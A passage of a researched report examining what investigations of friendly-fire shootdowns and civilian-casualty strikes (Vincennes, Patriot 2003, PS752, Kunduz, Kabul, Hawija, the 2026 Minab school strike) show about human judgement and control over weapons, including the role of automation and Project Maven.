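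The public evidence doesn't establish what kind of control the crew had. The Ministry writes that the crew launched the missile, while Hawley's account implies that Patriot units were working in automatic mode. The Ministry's figure of a minute also conflicts with Jacqueline Viteznik's figure of less than ten seconds to override the system in the same shootdown. The two figures may measure different intervals, but the British summary lacks the timestamps from the Patriot's side needed to check this.

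US Central Command blamed the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment and found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" without negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the equipment had failed, but listed this as one of eight contributory factors.

### An order that fired a missile by accident

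After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April 2003, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode and one of them fired. The missile switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

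A log of this engagement could make human control look better than it was, because it would show an order from a responsible officer followed at once by a launch. An investigator would need to know the system's mode to see that the order had the effect of a firing command, and would need the director's account to learn that he hadn't intended one.

The public learned little of this from the official findings, which Central Command took more than 20 months to release, according to a Washington Post article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The summary attributed the shootdown to two Patriot batteries misidentifying the jet and said that soldiers had violated launch procedures. It didn't describe the violations or explain the misidentification, according to the news report *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Hawley disputes the emphasis on the soldiers, arguing that the crews in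 both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. Readers of the summary alone can't judge between these accounts, because it doesn't identify the procedures.

Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during that campaign. They intercepted ballistic missiles in nine and destroyed friendly aircraft in two, an error rate of 18%.

### When the state that fired holds the evidence

On 8 January 2020 Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked US bases in Iraq hours earlier and expected retaliation. It denied shooting down the plane for three days, then admitted it. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, includes the case alongside the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns.

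Iran's accident investigators reported that the crew had not realigned the radar after the missile unit moved, which left its bearings wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be approaching the city. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not appear in the centre's recordings. Less than a minute later, he fired without approval, and he fired again about 30 seconds after that.

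Nearly all the evidence for this account comes from the missile unit and its commanders, and Iran controlled that evidence. Foreign experts attended when French specialists read the airliner's flight recorders in July 2020, but the recorders held data only from the aircraft. They could show that the flight was normal until the first explosion, but not how the radar was aligned, what the operator saw or whether he tried to call for permission.

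In 2021, a Canadian government forensic team reviewed the material it could obtain. It found no evidence that the shootdown was premeditated, but called Iran's account misleading and superficial and held senior Iranian officials responsible for failures such as leaving the airspace open. Canada could dispute Iran's explanation but could not provide a fuller one. The missing message is the clearest gap. The call may have failed, the operator may never have made it, or someone may have removed it from the recordings. Tamper-evident records could help rule out the last possibility.

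### The Gettysburg and the losses of 2026

On 22 December 2024 the USS Gettysburg, also a cruiser with the Aegis system, shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Nobody died. The crew had mistaken the returning jets for cruise missiles. Houthi forces in Yemen had just attacked the group with drones and missiles in response to US strikes, sooner than the crew expected, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

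Almost a year later, the Navy released a 152-page investigation that described a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Navy's summary, reproduced by Seawaves, lists too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, a lack of "forceful backup" on the ship and poor cohesion across the group. Forceful backup means that sailors speak up firmly when they think a superior is making a mistake. By listing this failure, the investigators treated the people around the captain as part of the control over the weapon.

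Ubiratã Online, a Brazilian news site, quotes the investigation's finding that the captain had low situational awareness and his team could not help him regain it. The Navy also said it had taken "appropriate accountability actions" over this and other mishaps in the same deployment, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. It is unclear from this phrase who faced consequences or why.

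The war with Iran has produced more cases, but the evidence on them is still thin. Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, report Central Command's preliminary assessment that "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft brought down an F-16 near the strait on 4 December 2026. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*, reports that a full investigation continues and that friendly fire also destroyed three US F-15s early in the war. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) attributes one of the F-15 losses to Kuwaiti forces. No findings on the F-15s appear to be public. The first official account of the Vincennes shootdown was wrong on speed, altitude and flight path, so preliminary statements about these losses are weak evidence.

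The five older cases differ most in who could examine the evidence:

| Case | Data kept | Who held it | Who saw it | Cause assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Tapes from the ship's radar, command and weapons computers, but not the senior officers' console actions | US Navy | US investigators; the public got a report with deletions | Crew errors under stress, without negligence; Iran partly responsible |
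| Tornado, 2003 | Aircraft's data recorder, wreckage and witness statements; no Patriot recordings listed | British and US forces | Investigators from both countries; the public got summaries | UK: eight factors, including broad criteria, training and failed identification equipment. US: the equipment failure |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Not described in reports of the public summary | US military | US investigators; the public got a summary | Misidentification and violated launch procedures |
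| Flight 752, 2020 | Flight recorders, plus the missile unit's and command centre's records | Iran | Foreign experts saw the flight recorder data; Iran controlled the military evidence | Misaligned radar and an operator who fired without approval |
| F/A-18 and USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Not described in the Navy's summary | US Navy | Navy investigators; the public got a 152-page report | Poor joint training, weak backup and lack of cohesion |

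In none of the five could an outside party independently check the firing unit's own data.

### Judging a decision after the outcome is known

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once we know it happened. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how an obscure historical conflict had ended rated that ending as more likely than people who didn't know. They also believed they would have given the same rating without being told.

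An investigator replaying the Vincennes tapes already knows that the target is an airliner, so the climb and the civilian code stand out. Rogers heard about the plane while his ship was manoeuvring violently and one of its guns had jammed. His crew also had reason to expect a military aircraft. Of the 150 aircraft that US ships in the Gulf had challenged by radio in the previous month, 125 were Iranian military and only two were commercial. These figures make the crew's first guess easier to understand, though they don't excuse the misreading of the altitude.

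Hawley sees hindsight bias in the Army's treatment of the F/A-18 case. A board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director on the grounds that he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thinks the crew never knew for certain that they had hit a jet. The board's argument depends on what the director's screen showed after launch and how prominently. Replaying the recording to officers who didn't know the outcome would test whether most of them would have aborted.

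Investigators can limit hindsight by judging a commander only on what he had been told. Fogarty did this with Rogers and found that he had acted prudently on the information he used. According to Ubiratã Online, the Gettysburg investigation applied a harsher standard and found the decisions to shoot "wrong when measured across the totality of information available" to the captain. Rogers might well have failed that test, because Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his own combat system.

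Each standard has a drawback for assessing human control. Fogarty's is fairer to the individual, but a captain could meet it while approving whatever his staff told him. The Gettysburg standard is more demanding, but investigators who know the outcome can easily overestimate how much of the available information anyone could have found and used in time. A report that applied both would separate the captain's reasoning from the quality of the information he received.

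Hindsight cannot affect evidence that predates an accident. Congress's audit office criticised Aegis testing as unrealistic three weeks after the Vincennes shootdown, but it based the criticism on interviews it had finished by March 1988, before the shootdown. Hawley warned about Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003.

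### Do inquiries stop too soon at the operator?

When Fogarty's findings leaked, the blame fell on the sailors who had misread the data rather than on the Aegis system, as Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported in 1988. Fogarty wrote that the system had functioned as designed. Ding objects that this leaves out whether the design was good. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which developed Aegis, had argued for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without it, operators had to compare readings taken at different times and calculate the change in their heads during combat. Fogarty's 153-page report mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA. Ding argues that this is because military officers usually staff these boards and want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials.

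*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) makes a related criticism of accident inquiries in general. Most trace a chain of events backwards and stop at a person who made a mistake, because it is hard to find an event that caused someone's decision. McCarthy's analysis of the Tornado shootdown starts with the people and equipment involved and moves up through the levels of command, asking why each one allowed the danger. This method would treat the missing communications equipment as a failure by whoever sent the battery to war without it.

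The criticism is only partly fair to the official reports. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens, and Crowe suggested displaying whether a plane was ascending or descending, which is close to what Jaffe had wanted. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon would both change the displays and test operators psychologically. The British board on the Tornado looked well beyond the crew. The criticism best fits the F/A-18 summary, which faulted the soldiers without giving details.

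An investigator who knows how an accident happened and looks for deeper causes can nearly always find an old design decision that, made differently, would have prevented it. Jaffe was also recalling events long afterwards. Spreading the cause across contractors, trainers and planners can leave nobody answerable for a particular shot. But design and training matter for judging human control because they determine what an operator could realistically have done. Hawley goes as far as saying that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

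Major General Michael Vane, then chief of air defence artillery, asked for the Army's own review of Patriot because he was worried about a "lack of vigilance" among crews and their "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. The researchers instead warned against putting too much blame on operators and pointed to decisions made during the system's development. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that Patriot had performed poorly at identifying friendly aircraft, and that training exercises had already exposed the problem.

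Later tests provide some of the best evidence on this dispute. The Army changed its training and added checks before firing, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred when tests of new Patriot software departed from the script. If different crews keep making the same mistake, the cause is probably the system or the training they share. Investigators could not have established this from the recording of a single shootdown.

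## What do civilian harm investigations reveal about the judgement behind a strike?

When a bomb hits a house, investigators often first have to find out whether any civilians died, whereas the crash is not in doubt when air defences hit the wrong aircraft. Armed forces investigate whether civilians died far more often than they ask why the people who approved the strike made a mistake, and only the second question bears on human control.

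### What a targeting file contains

The targeting file holds the documents behind a planned strike. Congress required a review of how the Pentagon handles civilian harm, and the research organisation RAND carried it out. The review, *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), lists the file's contents, including the intelligence on the target, the choice of weapon and an estimate of collateral damage, meaning harm to people and property outside the target. Legal advice and approvals usually belong in the file too. After the strike, staff can add aerial video, the strike log, messages from the chat channels used during the operation and a damage assessment.

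With a complete file, an investigator can compare what planners expected with what happened. If the planners estimated no civilian deaths and twelve civilians died, the investigator can look for the intelligence that was wrong or missing. The file also shows who approved the strike and what evidence they could have read, though not whether they read it.

Strikes in defence of troops under fire leave far fewer records because they aren't planned. Even for planned strikes, records go missing. McNerney and colleagues found that operators typed some strike logs by hand, and that some of the staff assessing allegations had no access to the classified network that held the damage assessments. When the military replaced the system that stored its strike video, one official had to fly to another country to fetch a hard copy of the database. Another official told the researchers that data was missing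 but he couldn't tell how much.

### From an allegation to an investigation

Since about 2014, US commands fighting in the Middle East, Afghanistan and Africa have handled allegations in roughly these steps:

1. Someone reports possible harm. It may be a pilot or analyst who noticed a body in the rubble, or a relative, journalist or monitoring group.
2. Staff make an initial assessment, mainly by checking whether a US strike matches the reported time and place. If none does, they can close the case.
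3. If one does, they write a credibility assessment, which decides whether US or coalition forces "more likely than not" killed or injured civilians.
4. A commander may order an investigation to establish further facts, including the cause. Commanders can also order one without waiting for the credibility assessment.
5. The command decides what to publish.

Finding an allegation "credible" at step 3 shows that civilians were harmed, but not whether anyone approved the strike carelessly. Evidence about judgement comes mostly from step 4, which is at the commander's discretion. According to U.S. Army guidance, a single officer usually conducts interviews and collects evidence in an informal investigation, while a formal one normally gives a named person a hearing.

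In an after-action review, the people who took part in an operation discuss what they meant to do, what happened, why, and what to change next time. The US Army developed the practice for training in the 1970s. It doesn't assign blame, because it works only if participants admit mistakes freely. An investigation, by contrast, can end a career, and McNerney and colleagues report that investigations carry a stigma of wrongdoing. They also report that people involved in an incident often never saw the results, so they couldn't learn from them.

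A unit's own review of a strike would probably give outsiders a franker account than a civilian harm investigation, but units hold these reviews for their own use and seldom publish them. Opening them to inspectors might also make participants more guarded.

### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. The crew meant to hit a government building a few hundred metres away, which Afghan forces said the Taliban had seized. The US military published a redacted report of its investigation in April 2016.

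The investigators could trace the mistake in detail. The crew had taken off early, without the usual briefing or the list of protected sites, and the equipment for sending video and messages failed in flight. After the aircraft moved away to avoid a missile, the coordinates the crew had been given led its targeting system to an open field. The crew therefore looked for a building that matched the verbal description and settled on the hospital. When the gunship came closer, the system pointed to the intended building, but the crew continued to rely on the description. They had seen no hostile activity at the hospital, and the ground commander who authorised the attack couldn't see either building.

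The strongest evidence that control was only nominal comes from the headquarters. About a minute before firing, the crew sent staff there the coordinates of the building they were about to attack. The staff had access to the list of protected sites, which included the hospital, but didn't notice the match. Because the message and the list both survived, investigators could establish that the staff had the information they needed to object. A minute is a short time for a busy officer to check a list, but software could have compared the coordinates with it almost instantly.

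The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. MSF asked for an independent international inquiry, but none took place, so the public account of what the crew and headquarters knew still comes from the force that carried out the attack.

### Eight hours of watching in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, three days after a bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 US troops and many Afghans, an American drone strike killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Analysts had followed his white Toyota for about eight hours because they had intelligence that the Islamic State would use such a car in another attack. They saw men loading containers into it and thought the containers held explosives, but the contents were almost certainly water.

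General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted its mistake on 17 September, a week after the New York Times published an investigation that used security-camera footage from Ahmadi's workplace.

The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then reviewed the strike. He found no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon punished nobody. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), an American advocacy group, also says this bias played a critical role. The video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought an observer would have had to be looking for one to notice. He recommended red teaming, the military term for assigning somebody to challenge the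 team's interpretation.

An inspector who judged control by decision time would have rated this strike highly. The analysts had hours to notice their mistake, but they used the time to collect more details that seemed to fit their suspicion. The drone video was accurate but did not show who Ahmadi was, which his employer could have told them.

### Studies of many files

Kunduz and Kabul had unusually thorough investigations. CIVIC's *In Search of Answers*, a 2020 study with Columbia Law School, gives a better idea of ordinary ones. It covers 228 US investigations of alleged civilian casualties in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm*, a Just Security article by members of the research team, reports that investigators visited the site in 16% of these cases and interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5%.

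Investigators sometimes made up for this by meeting witnesses elsewhere or asking local people for photographs. More often they relied on military records and military witnesses without explaining why, and commanders and legal reviewers accepted the conclusions anyway.

A site visit can reveal victims whom the military didn't know about. On 17 March 2017, an American aircraft dropped one bomb on two Islamic State snipers in Mosul. The bomb set off explosives stored in the building, which collapsed and killed more than 100 civilians. US and Iraqi forces had watched the building closely without learning that people were sheltering there. According to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Rarely Visits Bomb Sites or Talks to Survivors* (2020), it took a site visit to find the bodies on the lower floors. Reviewing the targeting file could not have revealed these people, because those who compiled it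 didn't know about them.

The New York Times obtained more than 1,300 of the military's credibility assessments, covering the air war against the Islamic State from September 2014 to January 2018, and published them in December 2021. None of the records included a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action. The military attributed only 4% of the cases it accepted as credible to mistaking civilians for fighters. At the sites Times reporters visited, this mistake was a major factor in 17% of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries.

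The visited sites weren't a random sample, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable. But one would expect a gap in this direction if assessors mostly reviewed the same kind of video that had convinced the people who approved the strike. Ahmadi's containers, for example, would have looked just as suspicious to an assessor watching the same video.

Misidentification was more prominent in Afghanistan, where the United States had many troops on the ground. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that works for the Navy, attributes about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused there to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. CNA concludes that a human decision at the moment of firing protects civilians less than campaigners hope, and that diplomats should concentrate on preventing mistaken attacks rather than on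 human control itself. It notes that forces in Afghanistan reduced civilian casualties, without apparent harm to their missions, after they began studying normal civilian activity before operations.

Strong evidence shows that soldiers are fallible, and it supports measuring control over the whole kill chain. But judging by outcomes is difficult because they are hard to see from the air. McNerney and colleagues cite a 2016 study of US operations in Afghanistan in 2010, in which video from aircraft missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where ground investigators later found them.

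In a Joint Staff review of 191 credible incidents in the war against the Islamic State, military sources identified all but 23, yet reports from outside the military accounted for 58% of the civilian casualties. McNerney and colleagues explain that the military is good at noticing a few people hit in the open or in a vehicle, but much worse at noticing people inside a collapsed building, where death tolls tend to be higher.

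### Missing records in the Netherlands

On the night of 2 June 2015 a Dutch F-16 bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside blew up and destroyed much of the surrounding neighbourhood, killing at least 70 civilians. The Dutch government didn't acknowledge its role until 2019. An independent commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, published its report in January 2025.

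The commission found that the Netherlands had relied heavily on American intelligence that it had little ability to check. Planners assumed that the damage would stay within the industrial area, although displaced families were living nearby. The standard American method of estimating collateral damage doesn't calculate the effect of explosives stored at the target, so a file could contain a properly completed estimate that left out the most important hazard. A Dutch officer could veto the strike, but that power was of limited use without independent information about the neighbourhood.

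The commission also criticised the defence ministry's poor records. The ministry had told the commission that the aircraft's video of the strike no longer existed, but a few weeks after the report came out, it announced that it had found footage at an air base. Even an inquiry with official backing depended on what the ministry could find in its own archives.

### Israel's fact-finding mechanism

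Israel's army has had a separate body for examining such incidents since 2014. Officers outside the chain of command that carried out the attack collect the facts and pass them to the Military Advocate General, the army's chief lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation.

Defenders point to this separation and to the review of the advocate's decisions by Israel's civilian attorney general and Supreme Court. An Israeli commission under the retired judge Jacob Turkel, with foreign observers, concluded in 2013 that the country's system for investigating such complaints generally met its legal obligations, though it recommended many changes. Critics object that the advocate also gives the army legal advice about its operations and may have to judge attacks carried out under that advice. The Israeli human rights group B'Tselem stopped referring complaints to the military in 2016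 because it thought the system protected soldiers. Action on Armed Violence, a British charity, counted 52 investigations reported between October 2023 and June 2025 and found that 88% had closed without a finding of fault or had no reported outcome.

Some of those cases may still be active, and a low rate of punishment doesn't by itself prove the findings were wrong. The army rarely releases the underlying evidence, so the public can't tell whether the findings were right.

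One exception followed the attack of 1 April 2024 that killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen. The army found within days that its staff had mistaken a bag for a gun, and dismissed two officers. Australia, which had lost a citizen, sent the retired air chief marshal Mark Binskin to review the case. Israel showed him unedited drone footage, and he judged the army's inquiry timely and, with some exceptions, sufficient. His review is rare evidence that a government can let an outsider examine strike footage, although Israel controlled his access.

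### The American programme and its dismantling

The Kabul strike and the New York Times files helped push the Pentagon to adopt a plan in August 2022 with 133 actions to prevent, investigate and respond to civilian harm. Several would have produced better evidence about the judgement behind strikes, including red teams to question targets, common terms for how certain an identification was, and a shared database of incidents.

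DoD OIG (2026), a report by the Pentagon's inspector general, found that seven of the plan's 11 objectives were mostly complete by February 2025 and the rest were partly complete. That month, officials proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the programme. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had not announced a decision by April 2026, but commands lost or reassigned staff. The Army halted its work on the plan and stopped paying for red-team instructors and for the database, which had been due to begin operating on 1 October 2025.

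The Joint Staff disputed the inspector general's conclusions and said commands still met their legal duties, but the inspector general says it supplied no additional evidence. The law still requires both a policy on civilian casualties and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the centre shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025 and developed an AI assistant to speed up its work. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the attack on the school in Minab. In August, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) raised the possibility of a partial restoration.

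In its annual count, published the same month, the Pentagon acknowledged that US operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). All 153 died in three incidents in Yemen, which killed 5, 80 and 68 people. The monitoring group Airwars had referred all three to the military, according to its *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Airwars documented at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents during the Yemen campaign, so the Pentagon accepted about two-thirds of the deaths but only a tenth of the incidents.

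The count of civilian deaths includes none from US attacks on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific. The government describes the people on board as "narco-terrorists", and *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) reports that officials called the Pentagon's assessment a "joke". Classifying the dead as combatants removes them from the count and removes the usual reason to investigate, although an investigator of human judgement would want to examine whether the attackers correctly identified the people on board.

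### Early Maven strikes and the limits of outside evidence

Secrecy can hide even the fact that software took part in a decision. During the raid on the Islamic State's leader in Barisha, Syria, in October 2019, an American attack hit a vehicle nearby, killing two men and maiming a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an article for Airwars and The Intercept, reports that Maven's software detected the vehicle after human observers missed it, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. These details became public only this year, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

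For almost seven years, outsiders didn't know to ask the most useful questions: what label the software gave the vehicle, with what confidence, and whether anyone looked at the video before the commander acted. The military reviewed the case again after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR but never released the results. The book's account suggests that Maven affected which vehicle the commander considered, but it doesn't establish whether he checked the detection carefully or simply accepted it.

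Airwars also compared alleged US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
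| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, a difference that could be due to chance. Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia and let lower-ranking commanders approve them, and either change could have raised the toll without Maven.

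Shabibi says that the number of strikes Maven aided remains classified. With a list of them, researchers could compare aided and unaided strikes made under the same rules in the same months. They would still need to allow for commanders using Maven on harder targets, but they could begin to separate its effect from that of the new policy. Airwars' data support the narrower conclusion that no public evidence shows Maven reduced harm in Somalia. Palantir, which builds the current Maven system, calls the technology critical to protecting civilians in war, but the Pentagon records that could test this claim are classified.

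### Strikes that leave no file to examine

Investigators open a file because someone suspects harm, so the files are a poor sample of decisions. In the earlier invented example, the careful and careless reviewers each approved 894 of 1,000 targets, but the careful one approved 30 wrong targets and the careless one 89. If every wrong target led to an investigation and no other strike did, a quarter of the 119 files would concern the careful reviewer. Investigators would never examine 805 of the careless reviewer's 894 approvals, or 90%, because those targets happened to be right.

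The selection is more severe in practice, because many strikes on wrong targets aren't investigated either. Harm is more likely to become known if it happened in the open, relatives can reach a phone, and a group such as Airwars is collecting reports. In Raqqa, Syria, the US-led coalition accepted responsibility for 178 civilian deaths, while a consortium led by Amnesty International and Airwars estimated between 774 and 1,600. Carelessness may well be most common during such intense fighting, when records are also thinnest and outside witnesses are hardest to reach.

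Casualty files can show investigators how particular approvals went wrong, as they did after Kunduz, but not how often officers approve strikes without checking, because the files leave out approvals that ended well. Estimating that rate would require a random sample of all strikes, including those with no allegation of harm, and the same questions about each: how old the footage was, who opened it, and whether anyone looked for evidence against the target. After-action reviews also cover strikes that ended well if units hold them after ordinary missions, but participants may not recognise an assumption as careless when it turned out to be true, so the second warehouse officer would probably report that everything had gone to plan.

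## What can outsiders learn about human judgement in the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, while children were in class. Journalists, lawyers, UN investigators and members of Congress have since spent months examining the strike. Anyone could study the building on satellite images, and outsiders worked out fairly quickly what it was and whose missile had hit it. But most of what they know about the people who approved the strike comes from unnamed officials.

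Published death tolls range from 156 to 182. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Minab's prosecutor and Amnesty International both give 156, although the victims the prosecutor listed (120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician) add up to 155. Two American outlets published higher early figures. Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026), in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* for NPR, gave at least 165, and Lawfare gave at least 175.

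News reports differ even on what Iranian state media counted. Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the state media count as 168 people, most of them children. CNN's report, carried by the station KEYT, gives it as 168 children and 14 adults.

### What anyone could see

A week after the strike, neither the United States nor Israel had claimed it. An Israeli military spokesperson told Human Rights Watch (2026) that the army was not aware of any Israeli strikes in the area, and President Trump at first blamed Iran.

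The physical evidence pointed to the United States. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis written soon after the first findings emerged, describes a video that the investigative group Bellingcat geolocated. The video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the Revolutionary Guards' naval base beside the school on the day of the school strike. Munitions experts who examined pictures of fragments for NBC News and CNN found them consistent with a Tomahawk, and no other country in the war is known to use that missile.

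Satellite pictures showed that the school building had once been part of the naval base. Between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between it and the base, the watchtowers disappeared and three public entrances opened. The school also had a painted sports field, blue and pink walls and years of online presence. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Reuters found it in a list of Iranian businesses.

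Amnesty found that guided weapons had hit the school directly, along with 12 structures in the base. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* also treats the school as the direct target of a precision strike. A direct hit on the school, one of 13 buildings struck, suggests that somebody had put it in the attack plan, whereas a stray missile would mainly raise questions about the weapon.

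The sequence of impacts is less clear. Just Security describes three missiles, while a later Bloomberg account has two hitting the school and its grounds. After the first impact, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents, and the next missile hit that room. If planners fixed every impact in advance, one approval covered all the missiles and nobody reassessed the target between them. Phone records and witnesses could help time the explosions, but only American records could show whether anyone in the chain of command was watching.

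### What officials told reporters

On 11 March, Bowman and colleagues, citing an official who was not authorised to speak publicly, reported that a preliminary American assessment had found the US at fault and that the military had opened a formal investigation. According to Just Security's summary of New York Times reporting, the main finding was that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labelled the school as part of the naval base, and that officers at US Central Command used that label to produce target coordinates without checking it against current images. Shalev writes that Admiral Brad Cooper acknowledged on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

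The Los Angeles Times found that an analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Congress's audit office had reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

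In July, CNN reported that commanders had also had a more direct prompt to recheck old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays the account of three sources, who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to do so, that senior officials bypassed them for "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. Analysts had been unable to update all the old intelligence before the war began.

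According to a second CNN report, described in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. By early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the usual last stage of damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the available intelligence. One source said this review couldn't run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon feared a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment undermined Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities.

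Bloomberg's investigation, published in September, cites officials involved in the unpublished Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises it for a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration. The officials described three failures that compounded one another: outdated intelligence, cuts to civilian-protection staff, and too much reliance on Maven under time pressure. Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

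These accounts fit together well, but they may not be independent, because they rely largely on unnamed officials, some of whom may have talked to several outlets. Kaine (2026), a Senate letter that mentions the 2019 note, cites public reporting for it and so adds no confirmation. The officials may also have wanted to shift blame, since an outdated database would implicate the intelligence agency and bypassed warnings would implicate commanders.

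### Two readings of the software's role

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people. They say the naval base was a deliberate target, meaning one that planners choose in advance, and that it probably came from Central Command's long-standing list. Military lawyers scrutinise that list, and reviewers look at each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare old and new pictures pixel by pixel, but it is unclear whether anyone asked in this case. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

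Bloomberg's account focuses more on how people used the software. Staff used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes, a job that had once taken hours. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it didn't. Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

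Both readings can be true. A person entered the wrong label or failed to change it, and other people may have relied on a program to catch such errors when nobody had given it that job. Erfan's headline therefore goes further than the article itself, in which the software neither invented the target nor fired at it. Just Security suggests an intermediate possibility, that Maven took in the old label and gave it "a false aura of analytical confidence", though officials have called an AI error unlikely. The Decoder reports that Maven, with Anthropic's language model Claude built in, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Knowing whether the school building was among them would show how far software influenced its selection.

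The CNN and Bloomberg accounts are harder to reconcile on warnings. CNN's sources describe a platform that warned users to recheck old data, while Bloomberg's describe staff who waited for a warning about Minab that never came. The two accounts may concern different programs. Or officials may have bypassed a general warning about the age of the data and received no specific warning that the Minab entry conflicted with other evidence.

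### The UN finding and its critics

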